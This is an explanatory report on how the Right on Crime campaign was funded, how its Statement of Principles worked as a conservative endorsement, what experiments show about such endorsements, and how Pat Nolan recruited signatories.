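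Most grants to TPPF are hard to trace because American nonprofits don't have to name their donors publicly. But TPPF's 2010 donor list appeared by mistake on a website that publishes nonprofits' tax filings, and The Texas Observer's *Revealed* reported its contents. The Public Welfare Foundation listed its own grants in *Making It Happen* (2009) and in the next year's report (2010). Information on a more recent grant comes from Grantable's *Texas Public Policy Foundation*, a database of tax filings.

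| Year | Funder | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Public Welfare Foundation | TPPF | $75,000 | Juvenile justice |
| 2009 | Public Welfare Foundation | Prison Fellowship | $100,000 | Winning support from conservative leaders, religious groups and media |
| 2010 | Public Welfare Foundation | TPPF | $175,000 | Adult and juvenile justice reform in Texas |
| 2010 | Public Welfare Foundation | Prison Fellowship | $100,000 | Outreach to conservative leaders, religious groups and media |
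| 2010 | Pew Charitable Trusts | TPPF | $354,420 | Criminal justice reform |
| 2010 | Chicago Community Foundation | TPPF | $203,760 | Criminal justice reform |
| 2024 | The Just Trust for Education | TPPF | $100,000 | Right on Crime |

The three outside gifts to TPPF in 2010 come to $733,180, about 16 percent of the $4.7 million on the donor list. Dunn gave $43,000 that year, not necessarily for criminal justice. So in the year Right on Crime launched, the largest identifiable sums for TPPF's work on prisons came from outside the conservative movement. The list does not show who paid for the launch itself. The Public Welfare Foundation's grant was for work in Texas. The Chicago gift came from a community foundation, and these usually pass on money from many donors, so its original source is unclear.

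Dagan and Teles stress that Pew and the Public Welfare Foundation backed organizations that conservatives had already built and paid for. Before the first of these grants, the Center had a conservative founder, a conservative director and several years of work behind it. This order protected the campaign, because opponents could have called the Center a front if the liberal money had come first.

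### What the outsiders did and what they left alone

Pew hired a conservative pollster to test messages, paid for some of Levin's and Nolan's advocacy, and organized and funded many of Madden's speaking trips. Madden spoke in the states where Pew and its partners were helping officials draft reforms, so a legislator could hear the conservative argument from a Texas Republican and then get free help writing the reforms. Adam Gelb, who directed the work at Pew, explained the emphasis on the right: "Conservatives hold the cards on this issue." Pew expected liberals to support the reforms once conservatives did.

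Neither foundation asked its grantees to sound like liberals. Seema Gajwani, who ran the Public Welfare Foundation's criminal justice program, told Dagan and Teles that TPPF and Prison Fellowship had never to her knowledge contradicted the goal she shared with them. "They use different words, which is what we want them to do," she said. Her foundation also funded the Texas Criminal Justice Coalition, so in 2010 it was paying a liberal and a conservative group to work on the same legislature. The funders neither hid nor advertised their support for conservatives, and they let conservatives take the credit. They lost little by this, since a foundation with its own endowment does not need publicity to raise money.

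Dagan and Teles conclude that the outsiders largely left framing and agenda to the conservatives. Their evidence suggests that this was truer of the framing than of the agenda. The idea of justice reinvestment came from George Soros's Open Society Institute, whose advocates proposed in 2003 to move prison money into schools, clinics and parks in the neighborhoods that lost the most people to prison. In a pilot project in Connecticut, most of the money went instead to other parts of the justice system, such as halfway houses and probation. Pew took over as lead funder, preferred the Connecticut version, and described it in terms of performance and accountability, the language conservatives already used about schools.

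So conservatives could describe the policies as they liked, but Pew and its partners had prepared much of the list they chose from. In 2013 a group of liberals, including leaders of the ACLU and of the Sentencing Project, which campaigns against mass imprisonment, criticized the reforms for cutting prison populations too little and for how they used the savings. It is hard to know whether conservative advocates would have gone further on their own, though Levin's 2007 proposal on drug possession was bolder than what Texas passed.

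TPPF may also have given its large donors more chance to be heard than this account suggests. On its donation page, it offered donors of $100,000 or more a private meeting to discuss its focus and strategy, and donors of $250,000 or more could attend board meetings and make suggestions. Pew's 2010 gift was above $250,000. Whether Pew ever used the privilege is unknown, and Dagan and Teles, who interviewed people on both sides, found no sign that Pew dictated anything.

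### An outside funder explains itself

In 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended $200,000 for Pat Nolan, who by then was running the Center for Criminal Justice Reform at the American Conservative Union Foundation. The American Conservative Union organizes CPAC, the largest annual gathering of American conservative activists. Open Philanthropy's *American Conservative Union Foundation — Center for Criminal Justice Reform (2016)* (2016) sets out the reasoning behind the grant and the funder's doubts about it, which foundations rarely publish.

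Open Philanthropy wanted to build new constituencies for reducing imprisonment, and it saw Nolan as a central figure who was short of time and had no staff. The grant would pay for one assistant ($120,000 in salary and $30,000 in benefits) and for social media contractors ($50,000). The assistant would free up Nolan's time by standing in for him with Congress, state officials and allied groups, turning his ideas into written material, and keeping in touch with people who came to CPAC. Open Philanthropy had looked for a conservative with the right relationships, and its program officer, Chloe Cockburn, who already knew of Nolan's work, had asked him for a proposal in the fall of 2015.

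It listed three reservations:

- Nolan's center might spend too much time on causes that conservatives liked but that would free few prisoners. Its example was *mens rea* reform, which would make prosecutors prove more often that defendants knew they were doing wrong.
- The money would go through an organization with whose other views Open Philanthropy partly disagreed. Nolan had given assurances that his center ran its work and money largely independently.
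- It might never be clear what the grant had achieved, because nobody could observe what Nolan would have done without an assistant.

Open Philanthropy did not forbid work on *mens rea*. It planned to ask afterwards which issues the center had worked on, how many contacts it had gathered and how many articles, meetings and joint letters it had produced. It would review progress after six months and, after a year, try to judge whether the center had affected federal sentencing reform. On the third reservation, Open Philanthropy mostly trusted Nolan's judgment that he was missing opportunities. It may have stated its doubts politely because Nolan's staff reviewed the page before publication. Even so, those doubts are more specific than anything Pew or the Public Welfare Foundation said publicly about their grants to conservatives.

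Open Philanthropy renewed the grant with $206,000 in 2017, to maintain staffing, and gave another $212,000 in 2018, $225,000 in 2019 and $150,000 in 2021. The five grants total $993,000. The four renewals suggest that the funder was satisfied, but they do not measure the effect on legislation.

Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is one of the largest funders of work on AI safety. Its main donors are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2026 Fox News attacked its record on criminal justice, for which it had given about $130 million, mostly to progressive groups. The recipients included Color of Change, which called for defunding the police, and JustLeadershipUSA, which compares the prison system to slavery. In reply, a spokesperson pointed to the funder's support for Nolan's center. The spokesperson added that the First Step Act, a federal prison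 and sentencing law that President Trump signed in 2018, had passed while the funding was under way, but did not credit the grants with the law.

The defense had some merit, but the five grants to the American Conservative Union Foundation were less than 1 percent of the $130 million. Fox News reported an even smaller total of $612,000, which does not match the funder's own pages. A conservative group working on AI risk that accepted money from Coefficient Giving could expect critics to bring up the same list of grantees. Nolan could withstand that criticism because he had been a conservative activist since his youth, but a new group with no record on the right would find it harder.

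### What a host costs

TPPF's reputation came from positions that many of its new partners opposed. The Public Welfare Foundation celebrated the passage of President Obama's health care law on the first page of its 2009 report. The same year, it gave $60,000 to a San Antonio group trying to get more Latinos in Texas insured. TPPF had fought in 2005 to keep tight limits on how long Texans could stay enrolled in Medicaid and children's health insurance before renewing. The Texas Observer's *The Money Behind Texas' Most Influential Think Tank* (2014) accused it of helping to block an expansion of Medicaid. The liberal foundation was supporting one part of TPPF while other parts worked against the foundation's grantees.

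A grant restricted to one purpose can still help a host's other programs, because it frees up general funds. That risk was smaller here, since conservative money for prison reform was scarce and TPPF might not have spent much of its own on the subject anyway. But this also left the program more dependent on outside funders.

TPPF's donors were a liability too. Its 2010 donors included Koch Industries, ExxonMobil and tobacco companies. Luminant, an electricity company, and two sister firms gave $110,000, and TPPF argued fiercely against federal pollution rules that threatened Luminant's coal plants. The director of Texans for Public Justice, a watchdog group, told The Texas Observer that the foundation thought what its donors wanted it to think. A former TPPF vice president said that in the 1990s it had pitched research to businesses that would benefit from the results. TPPF replied that it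 no longer worked that way, if it ever had. Companies also give to groups that already agree with them, so the overlap between donors and positions does not prove that donations shaped TPPF's views.

The GEO Group, which runs private prisons, gave TPPF $15,000 in 2010, and in 2007 Levin had suggested lifting the caps on private prisons as a fallback. Yet in 2012 he told Washington Monthly, "We certainly don't need to be building new prisons," public or private. If GEO was hoping for research that favored new prisons, it did not get it. But its gift was tiny beside Pew's, so we can't infer much from this case about what would happen if a host's largest donors had a stake in the outcome.

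A host think tank also works on other issues. The Texas Public Policy Foundation (TPPF)'s 2011 annual report, *Come and Take It*, lists criminal justice as one of nine policy areas, alongside energy, states' rights, higher education and a new center for supply-side economics. A change of president or of large donors could have made criminal justice a lower priority. That has not happened at TPPF, which was still receiving grants for Right on Crime in 2024.

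The outside funders were the ones who moved on. The Public Welfare Foundation had made more than 800 grants for health reform since 1992. In June 2010, after the new health law had passed, its board voted to close the program, and the money went to criminal and juvenile justice. Reformers in that field gained from the decision, but a board that dropped one cause after a success could later drop theirs too. Open Philanthropy dropped criminal justice in 2021, moving the work into a separate organization, Just Impact, with $50 million to spend over three and a half years. Its support for Nolan's center ended the same year.

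## The Statement of Principles and how it works as an endorsement

Outside funders could pay for analysis and travel, but only conservatives could vouch that a policy was conservative. Right on Crime collected these endorsements in its *Statement of Principles*, which is short enough to fit on a leaflet with the signatories' names. It consists of a few opening paragraphs, six numbered principles and a closing appeal.

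### What signatories declare

The signatories write as members of "the nation's conservative movement". They affirm constitutionally limited government, transparency, individual liberty, personal responsibility and free enterprise before turning to crime, where they call public safety a core responsibility of government. A conservative reader therefore learns that the signatories are fellow conservatives before meeting any new idea. The sentence on public safety also preempts the suspicion that limited government means leaving crime unpunished.

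In the next paragraph, signatories say that conservatives rightly expect government services to produce the best results at the lowest cost, but have too rarely applied this test to criminal justice. They add that corrections spending has become the fastest-growing part of state budgets after Medicaid. This criticizes conservatives only for applying their principles inconsistently, so a politician who had voted for new prisons for twenty years could sign without recanting. The campaign's website was apparently more candid. In *Right on Crime Smart on Crime*, Wilson (2011), Colorado's state public defender, relayed to a state commission a press report that conservatives were admitting on the site that they may have been wrong about parts of anticrime policy.

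Signatories also keep the phrase "tough on crime" and extend it to spending. They accept that prisons are needed for dangerous offenders and career criminals, but hold that prison can make low-risk offenders more dangerous. A voter who cares only about safety could favor less imprisonment for that reason.

The first numbered principle calls for performance measures covering public protection, crime rates, reoffending, restitution to victims and cost. Prisons can do well on the first two, because prisoners cannot commit crimes outside. They tend to do badly on cost, and on restitution because prisoners earn little, so the choice of measures already favors alternatives to prison.

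Conservatives often complain that public agencies get bigger budgets when they fail, and the fifth principle applies this complaint to prisons. Signatories want to replace a system that "grows when it fails" with one that rewards results. Wilson's slides give an example from Arizona, where probation departments receive a share of the state's savings if they send fewer people back to prison without an increase in new convictions. Texas attached a similar condition to the probation money it gave its counties in 2005.

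Politicians had often justified long sentences in the name of victims. The second principle describes victims, taxpayers and the public as "consumers" of the justice system, and says a victim's conception of justice should weigh heavily in choosing a punishment. Three of the six principles mention restitution, which suggests a preference for punishments in which offenders work and pay their victims. Levin (2015) told a House committee that the campaign wanted to give victims a greater role through restorative justice and collect more of the restitution they were owed. But a victim may think justice requires a longer sentence, and nothing in the text rules that out.

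Personal responsibility had been another argument for prison, on the grounds that criminals chose their crimes and deserved the consequences. The third principle groups it with work, restitution, community service and treatment, as something an offender should practice. The fourth principle relies on families, charities and religious groups to reform offenders, which gives churches a role and requires little of government. It covers only "amenable" offenders, which excludes those whom few voters would want released.

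Under the sixth principle, criminal law should be reserved for conduct that is blameworthy or threatens public safety, and government should not use it to expand itself or restrict economic freedom. This addresses conservatives' objections to criminal penalties for breaking business regulations, a subject TPPF's Center for Effective Justice had worked on since its first year. Of the principles, it has the least to do with prison growth, because very few state prisoners are serving time for regulatory offenses, but it gave business conservatives their own reason to sign.

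### What the text leaves out

The Statement does not mention race, drugs, mandatory minimum sentences or the death penalty. It also names no bill, proposes no sentence lengths and sets no target for the number of prisoners. According to Washington Monthly, African Americans made up about 40 percent of US prisoners, three times their share of the population. The magazine called this racial skew the most glaring problem in American criminal justice and found that the conservative critique had largely overlooked it.

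The libertarian blogger Mark Draughn reviewed the principles two days after the launch and found nothing about protecting innocent people from punishment, the rights of the accused or police misconduct. Draughn also asked what "blameworthy" meant and which conduct the signatories thought should not be a crime, but neither is explained in the text. Draughn particularly disliked the line that a good justice system ensures that liberty "does not lead to license", taking it as proof that conservatives could not commit to liberty without a reservation. But the campaign wanted the approval of people whom that reservation would reassure.

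A more specific text would have lost some of the signatories. The political scientist John DiIulio had long argued for prisons, while Richard Viguerie, a pioneer of conservative direct mail, had long opposed the death penalty. Grover Norquist wanted smaller government and thought spending on crime control was no more certain to produce results than spending on schools. Tony Perkins of the Family Research Council, a Christian conservative group, spoke of prisoners as human beings "created in the image of God". Each could find a principle that matched an existing conviction without accepting the others' reasons, whereas a list of bills would have forced them to negotiate.

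Because it is so vague, the Statement settles very little. A legislator who wants to close prisons and one who wants longer sentences for violent crime can both quote it accurately. Signatories who wanted to go further had to do so elsewhere. In a collection of essays from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, David Keene wrote about the mental health system, which the Statement also omits, and Levin wrote about a system that rewards results.

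### Who may sign, and who did

Right on Crime does not add people who hold public office or are running for it. Almost every politician on its list is a former governor, speaker or legislator. But people who sign first and win office later can stay. Asa Hutchinson, a former head of the federal Drug Enforcement Administration, was already a signatory when he was elected governor of Arkansas in November 2014, and Right on Crime congratulated him the next day. The current list marks him as a "signatory emeritus", along with John McCollister, who signed as a member of a Nebraska think tank and later served in that state's legislature.

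The rule may have a legal purpose, since TPPF is a charity and federal tax law bars charities from taking part in election campaigns. It also helps politically, because at the next election opponents could use the statement against an officeholder who had signed it, and Right on Crime would have to answer for that person's votes.

Rick Perry's signature shows how the rule works. He left the governorship of Texas in January 2015, signed in March, and soon ran for president again. Right on Crime's announcement quoted him as saying that a big, expensive prison system without second chances "isn't conservative policy", and he repeated the claim that Texas had saved $2 billion. TPPF's president, Brooke Rollins, credited him with the reforms that had made the campaign possible. The announcement dates those reforms to 2005, under his leadership, though he vetoed the probation bill that year.

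The rule did not prevent signatories from later running for office. When Levin listed prominent signatories for the House committee in July 2015, two of them, Perry and the former Florida governor Jeb Bush, were running for the Republican presidential nomination. Levin could name them as supporters without endorsing either, because both had signed before they ran.

The list of signatories grew quickly at first. Edwin Meese and Newt Gingrich had signed before the launch. In the week after it, Right on Crime added William Bennett, who had directed federal drug policy under the first President Bush, and George Kelling, a criminologist who co-wrote "Broken Windows", the essay that inspired police crackdowns on minor disorder. Wilson's slides from March 2011 list 35 names. Fourteen came from state think tanks, each in a different state, so the Statement already had local backing in much of the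 country as well as support in Washington.

Bush signed in September 2011. Levin said in the announcement that the signature would make the movement more credible nationally and give it momentum in Florida, one of its best opportunities (Right on Crime, 2011). Wilson's list had included one person from a Florida organization. The current list has 14 signatories with Florida careers, including four former state senate presidents or house speakers who held office during or shortly after those years. This fits Levin's prediction, though they may have signed for reasons other than Bush's example.

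By the campaign's count, Perry joined 80 earlier signatories. The campaign now advertises more than 90, but its page lists about 87 names. Its counts and dates are inconsistent. When former senator Jim DeMint signed, some time after Perry, Right on Crime still gave the total as "more than 60". It also dated Hutchinson's signature to 2013, although Wilson's slides already included him in 2011.

### Identity vouching

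Dagan and Teles call what the signatories did "identity vouching." They take the underlying idea from Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor, who argues that studies and randomized trials cannot persuade ideologically committed people until they are convinced the findings do not threaten their identity.

Suppose a conservative legislator hears that drug treatment costs less than prison and does not increase crime. If the claim seems to come from liberals, accepting it means siding with them, and the legislator finds reasons to dismiss it. Once Meese or Bennett endorses the same claim, accepting it no longer looks disloyal, so the legislator may consider it. Dagan and Teles think moderates make poor messengers because their approval would only confirm the suspicion that the idea is liberal. The most useful signatory is someone with a record of being hard on crime.

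Dagan and Teles cite the political scientist David Karol, who argues that vouching, even by trusted messengers, is unlikely to work against a major organized group in a party's coalition. For example, environmentalists tried to win over evangelicals on global warming with the idea of "creation care", a religious duty to protect nature. Leading conservative evangelicals fought it because they saw that it would divide them from the energy companies that Republicans depend on.

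Reason's *Conservatives Against Incarceration*, a review of Dagan and Teles's book on the subject, raises a different objection. The reviewer thinks the book explains how conservatives changed better than why, and that without the burden of paying for prisons that often failed, the same activism would have produced only "speaking engagements and ornamental change." The Texas legislature turned away from new prisons, largely because of their cost, more than three years before the Statement appeared, which supports this view. The signatures could only have affected what came later.

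### What experiments show

The best direct evidence on crime policy comes from *The Stability of Criminal Justice Policy Views* (Esberg, Mummolo and Westwood, 2020), which reports six survey experiments with more than 11,000 Americans. In the first three, some participants were told that the national homicide rate had fallen between 2000 and 2015. Most people had believed the opposite. Those who saw the figures were 42 to 55 percentage points more likely to answer correctly that the rate had fallen, but their views on sentencing and policing hardly changed.

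The fourth experiment tested an endorsement. The researchers randomly divided 1,098 people into five groups. One group, the control, read about a European soccer match, and another read statistics showing that crime had fallen. The other three read a message from a senator of their own party, Mitch McConnell for Republicans and Elizabeth Warren for Democrats, who questioned tough-on-crime policies and pointed out that the United States had more prisoners than China. One of the three read the message alone, one read it with the crime statistics, and one read a version in which the senator argued that falling crime made such policies less necessary.

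Identity vouching predicts that facts will count for more when a trusted insider presents them, but they did not. No message changed views on any policy, including the two the senators had named, "three strikes" laws and voting rights for people with felony convictions. Two messages appeared to affect views on prison spending, but the effect disappeared once the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

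The experiment has limits as a test of Right on Crime. Each group had only about 220 people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. The main results also combine Republicans and Democrats. McConnell had no special reputation on crime, whereas Bennett and Hutchinson had directed the drug war. One message in a survey is also a weak substitute for years of hearing the same position from many trusted people.

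The fifth experiment used pressure from ordinary members of a participant's own group. The researchers told people, falsely, that most participants of their race, gender and party disagreed with them on mandatory minimum sentences. In the sixth, participants wrote an argument for the side they opposed and could win $20 for a good one. The table shows, in percentage points, how many more people changed their opinion than in the control group.

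| What participants received | Extra share who changed opinion | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Crime statistics only | 3.6 | –2.6 to 9.8 |
| Group's view only | 1.9 | –4.2 to 8.0 |
| Group's view and crime statistics | 6.4 | 0.2 to 12.6 |
| Writing the other side's case | 13.8 | 7.8 to 19.8 |
| Writing the other side's case, with crime statistics | 13.8 | 7.8 to 19.8 |

The third row fits identity vouching, since facts and group approval worked in combination but not separately. But the result barely reaches statistical significance, and the researchers could not reliably distinguish it from the effect of the group's view alone. They also pushed each person away from whatever opinion they already held, so the result measures willingness to change, not support for reform. The effects hardly spread from mandatory minimums to related policies, which is a poor sign for a statement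 of general principles if it is meant to change public opinion on particular laws.

Yogev (2024), in *Criminal Justice Reform*, also found little evidence that party endorsements influence support for reform. Yogev asked people to choose between reform proposals with randomly varied features, then ran a follow-up survey experiment on which groups supported a proposal. White participants and people of color both followed cues from Black voters, though how closely depended on their racial attitudes. *Criminology* later published the work as *How do people react to policy reform?* (2026). If the finding holds, a list of conservative leaders may not be the most persuasive endorsement for the general public, and the campaign may have given up a useful one by leaving race out.

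Field evidence on other issues is more favorable to endorsements. In *How Do Citizens React When Politicians Support Policies They Oppose?*, Broockman and Butler worked with state legislators, who sent some of their constituents a letter taking a position those constituents opposed. Other constituents received no letter. The letters moved opinion significantly toward the legislator's position. People may give more weight to a letter from their own representative than to a senator's message in a survey, or their views on crime may be harder to change than views on other subjects.

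All these experiments tested ordinary citizens, while the campaign mainly aimed at politicians and activists. Nolan told Washington Monthly that the signatories wanted "total legitimacy" for reform among conservatives. According to Dagan and Teles, Keene wanted to make reformist views respectable and to restrain those who might "jump on and exploit law and order". Neither aim required voters to change their minds. A legislator only had to believe that fellow Republicans would not attack a vote for reform, or would look foolish attacking something Meese had signed.

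Some evidence suggests this happened. Gingrich called for fewer prisoners in 2011, and none of his rivals for the 2012 presidential nomination used it against him. The Republican platform that year endorsed rehabilitation in prison. But crime had also become a minor issue for voters by then, so his rivals may have seen nothing to gain from attacking him. No experiment has tested whether lists of signatories change legislators' behavior, which is the effect that matters most here.

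### Were voters already willing?

If voters already accepted alternatives to prison, politicians needed reassurance more than the public needed persuading. Yogev's work gives some support to this. Using surveys in San Francisco and a national sample, Yogev found that voters wanted less harsh punishment out of moral concern, but did not want the law to cover less conduct because they wished to deter crime. This contradicts the conclusion many commentators drew after San Francisco voters removed a reform-minded district attorney in 2022, which was that voters wanted a return to tough-on-crime policies.

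The Statement largely fits those preferences. Its first five principles concern how the system should treat offenders. Only the sixth would narrow the reach of the criminal law, and it is aimed more at regulation than at theft or drug dealing, which are closer to what the San Francisco dispute was about. But Yogev's research came long after the launch, so it isn't evidence of what voters thought in 2010, and it doesn't separate out Texans or conservatives.

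Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs also reports that polls show strong public support for fairer and more accountable criminal justice policies, but it gives no figures and was promoting a reform initiative at the time. Support for such general aims is also weak evidence of support for a particular bill. Madden and Whitmire, for example, started with probation because they doubted that Texans would accept earlier releases.

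### Is signing cheap?

An obvious objection is that signing is easy and commits the signer to nothing. The text contains no promise to act, and the rule on officeholders excludes the people who could act. By contrast, when Perry was a presidential candidate in June 2015, he signed the Taxpayer Protection Pledge of Norquist's group, Americans for Tax Reform, promising to oppose and veto any tax increase, as The Washington Times (2015) reported. He had also signed it as governor. Voters can check whether a politician has kept that pledge, but nobody can check whether a retired governor has kept the Statement of Principles.

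The objection is right about commitment, but the signatures also let other people draw on the signatories' reputations. Levin cited them to a House committee, and Wilson, a public defender with no conservative standing, put the list on a slide before presenting the principles. For this purpose, a signature needs only to be believable and a little surprising. Signing also carried some risk, since a conservative who challenges the movement's position may look like a sellout. That risk shrank as the list grew and signatories had more allies, so an observer learns less from a name added after 80 others than from one of the first 35.

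Some signatories did more than sign. Perry wrote an article for The Federalist, a conservative online magazine, explaining why he signed, and Right on Crime republished part of it. He also appeared in a campaign video that May and contributed a chapter on the Texas model to the Brennan Center's collection. He might have done all this anyway, since he had defended the Texas reforms for years, but the campaign gave him an occasion and an audience.

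After the 2024 election, Right on Crime became a signatory itself, joining 13 other organizations, including the ACLU, JustLeadershipUSA and the liberal Center for American Progress, to launch a set of bipartisan criminal justice principles. In 2010, liberal names beside those of Meese and Norquist would have undermined the Statement's claim to be conservative. By the time of the joint principles, Right on Crime had its own conservative reputation to lend to them.

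## How the signatories and the staff were recruited

Three months after the launch, 35 people had signed the Statement of Principles, but TPPF had very few staff working on the campaign. Signatories lent their reputations, and many of the best known joined because Pat Nolan, a longtime ally, asked them. Paid staff did the research, writing and travel. Most of them were lawyers little known outside their profession.

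### How Nolan changed his mind

Nolan grew up in Los Angeles, and he told Washington Monthly that crime had touched everyone in his family and all his neighbors there. He joined a police youth program and Young Americans for Freedom, a conservative activist group, and in 1966 he volunteered in Ronald Reagan's first campaign for governor. He won a seat in the California State Assembly in 1978 and led its Republicans from 1984 to 1988. He pressed for the death penalty, helped pass harsh sentencing laws and sponsored a wave of prison building. It included Pelican Bay, which keeps people in long-term solitary confinement, and he later regretted his part in it, according to The Marshall Project's *How the Right Got Religion on Justice* (2015).

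In 1988 FBI agents posing as representatives of a shrimp-processing company gave Nolan two $5,000 checks. They wanted help with a state loan guarantee, which he had already voted for. One check was made out to a Republican campaign committee. The other had no payee, and he filled in the name of another party fund. Prosecutors charged him in 1993 with racketeering, extortion and money laundering, among other counts. Nolan insisted he had backed the loan because it promised jobs. But he had young children and feared a long sentence if he lost at trial, so he pleaded guilty to one count of racketeering and was sentenced to 33 months. The Marshall Project reports that he served 25 months in two low-security prisons. In *I Was in Prison and You Visited Me*, Nolan and Stirling (2024) give 29 months in federal custody, which may include time elsewhere.

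Nolan was as conservative when he left prison as when he entered, but he no longer trusted law enforcement. He thought the agents and prosecutors in his case had not wanted the truth, and he wondered how many other defendants had pleaded guilty for the same reason he had. He had also assumed that prisons prepared inmates for release, but found that they mostly just held them.

He began lobbying other conservatives while still a prisoner. In a 1994 article for the *California Political Review*, he attacked President Clinton's crime bill and asked why conservatives expected prison bureaucracies to behave better than the tax authorities. The Statement of Principles made much the same argument sixteen years later. In 1995 he used his telephone privileges to urge Republicans in Congress to punish crack and powder cocaine equally. By his own account he won over 34 House Republicans, then lost half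 of them when Clinton's attorney general, Janet Reno, endorsed the harsher penalties for crack. This first attempt at recruiting failed, and it had started with one of the hardest requests he could make.

Charles Colson then gave him a job. Colson had started Prison Fellowship to teach Christianity to prisoners. He visited the state prison at Walla Walla, Washington, after guards had beaten prisoners, and told state legislators at a prayer breakfast that it was the country's most dangerous prison. When officials asked for his help, he agreed, because he thought prisoners would doubt a ministry that ignored the conditions they lived in. In 1983 Prison Fellowship's board set up Justice Fellowship as a separate organization to work on policy.

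Colson was too busy with the ministry to give Justice Fellowship much attention, and it languished. Republican friends told him about Nolan, who they said was equally at ease talking about God and dealing with politicians. In the spring of 1996, while Nolan was still in custody, Colson offered him the job of running Justice Fellowship. When Nolan arrived, Prison Fellowship already had about 50,000 volunteers and a couple of hundred thousand donors. Many of the volunteers had met prisoners, and Dagan and Teles think these meetings did a great deal to change how evangelicals saw prisoners.

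### Easy causes first

Nolan's first campaign defended Prison Fellowship's own work. In 1996 Harry Reid, a Democratic senator from Nevada, proposed sharply limiting prisoners' First Amendment lawsuits. Many prosecutors liked the idea because it would stop frivolous suits, but it would also have made it harder for prisoners to challenge a warden who kept religious groups out. Justice Fellowship asked its volunteers, donors and churches to write to Congress, and it delivered piles of letters to every office. Nolan organized a press conference at which Ted Kennedy and John Ashcroft, a conservative Republican senator, defended prisoners' right to worship. Reid dropped the proposal.

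This required very little of conservatives. They already cared about religious freedom, the proposal came from a Democrat, and supporters only had to write a letter. Nolan and Stirling recall that legislators who had barely heard of Prison Fellowship learned about it from this fight, and that dozens later sponsored its reforms. In 1997 the Supreme Court struck down most of a federal law protecting religious freedom, including prisoners' religious freedom. Prison Fellowship campaigned for a replacement, which Congress passed in 2000.

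The next cause was prison rape. Michael Horowitz, a veteran of the Reagan administration, chose it because he was looking for issues that would show conservatives had a heart. He negotiated with the Justice Department and state prison officials, while Nolan worked on members of Congress. The firm that handled Colson's fundraising letters wanted nothing to do with the subject because it made people uncomfortable, but the volunteers agreed to help. The moral question was simple for evangelicals, but the Prison Rape Elimination Act of 2003 took them a step further than the religious freedom fight, because they had to say that the state was failing prisoners in general, not only Christian ones.

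Nolan's allies then backed the Second Chance Act, which gave the states federal money to help released prisoners. This was harder because conservatives had to support new spending on people who had committed crimes. Rob Portman, then a Republican congressman from Ohio, championed the bill. By Nolan's account, Prison Fellowship and Portman's office persuaded President George W. Bush to endorse the idea in his 2004 State of the Union address. The Southern Baptist Convention and the Family Research Council also supported the bill, and Bush signed it in 2008. According to Washington Monthly, the earlier campaigns had given conservatives confidence that anything Prison Fellowship negotiated with liberals would fit conservative principles.

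Some of these religious groups stayed to work on the sentencing disparity between crack and powder cocaine, the issue on which Nolan had lost in 1995. The Fair Sentencing Act of 2010 reduced that disparity from 100:1 to 18:1. Nolan's years of recruiting probably helped, but crime had also fallen a long way by then, and voting for lighter drug sentences was less risky than in 1995.

Nolan did not plan most of this sequence. Reid, the Supreme Court and Horowitz each gave him an issue. He took up those that suited evangelicals and used each success to ask for something a little harder. Dagan and Teles describe the early reformers as content with small opportunities, and think they chose issues more for their emotional and political appeal than for their importance to policy. Prison rape was a terrible problem, but a law against it could do little to reduce the number of prisoners.

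Liberals helped keep the requests small. The Washington office of George Soros's Open Society Institute managed a left-right coalition for the Second Chance Act. The coalition never adopted a name, and its members could join one initiative and stay out of the next. A conservative group could therefore support a single bill without a lasting public tie to Soros.

### From lunches to signatures

Nolan also recruited old friends from Young Americans for Freedom and the Reagan campaigns, some of whom had spent years demanding harsher sentences. Dagan and Teles report that he and Colson first consulted them informally and asked for favors such as a phone call or a written endorsement. Those who agreed often did more later.

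The regular meetings began after Bush's re-election in 2004. The Marshall Project reports that Nolan attended a seminar in Richmond, Virginia, where conservatives discussed what to do with their larger majorities, and that Grover Norquist and David Keene separately urged him to unite the movement's factions on criminal justice. Washington Monthly says Nolan made the first move, calling Keene and Richard Viguerie for advice. Both accounts may be right. By asking for advice rather than agreement, Nolan gave his friends a part in the project before they had committed to anything.

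Nolan hosted occasional off-the-record lunches. The guests included libertarians from the Cato Institute, lawyers from the Federalist Society, Christian conservatives from the Family Research Council, and Norquist, who represented opponents of taxes. They could agree that government had overreached. Their early ideas were modest and mostly federal, such as creating a commission to trim federal criminal law, modeled on the one that had closed military bases, and routing every bill that created a new crime through the judiciary committees. Little came of these ideas, but the group got used to working together. Viguerie told The Marshall Project that when Nolan said something, it was "kind of the final word."

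Until 2010 Nolan had to assemble a new list of prominent names for each bill. The Statement of Principles solved this problem because its signatories had already agreed to be named. Nolan compared it to "Henry Ford inventing the assembly line." The Marshall Project reports that he and Levin came up with the idea together, but Washington Monthly reports that Levin had already decided to start Right on Crime when Nolan heard about it and offered his support and contacts.

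Nolan's friend Arnold Steinberg met him when both were teenagers working for Reagan. In *President Trump's Pardon of Pat Nolan*, Steinberg (2019) writes that Nolan also recruited the evangelical leaders James Dobson and Ralph Reed, the conservative activist Brent Bozell, and Ward Connerly, who campaigned against racial preferences. Nolan did not recruit everyone, and Levin, who knew the state think tanks through the State Policy Network, probably brought in many of the signatories who worked for them.

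### Two conversions

In a 1993 article for *The American Spectator* titled "Making Crime Pay", Norquist urged conservatives to use crime to win elections now that the Cold War was over. He changed his view gradually, as people he respected brought him reform ideas. "When Dave Keene would say, 'What about this?' I'm willing to listen," he told Dagan and Teles. In 2011 he told a Washington audience that conservatives had been too busy with more obvious government waste to look at how the state fought crime.

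It's less clear why Norquist changed his mind. Money is the obvious reason, but he called the savings "pennies" beside federal programs such as Medicare and Social Security. He thought prisons mattered to state legislators, for whom they were one of the few large costs they could cut. He also had little to lose, because the change didn't affect the pledge against tax increases he was known for, and crime had lost much of the electoral value he had seen in it in 1993. His case shows that a friend could get him to consider the idea, but he might have been harder to persuade while the issue was still winning votes.

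Newt Gingrich had more to take back, because he had co-written the Contract with America, the 1994 Republican platform that promised more imprisonment. He told The Marshall Project that high rates of reoffending had changed his mind, and called it "stunningly stupid" to run a system that keeps sending people back to jail. He told Dagan and Teles that Colson and Nolan "educated me and brought me along." The two explanations fit together if Colson and Nolan showed him the reoffending figures. But both are recollections from years later, when reform had become respectable, and he did not say when he changed his mind in either.

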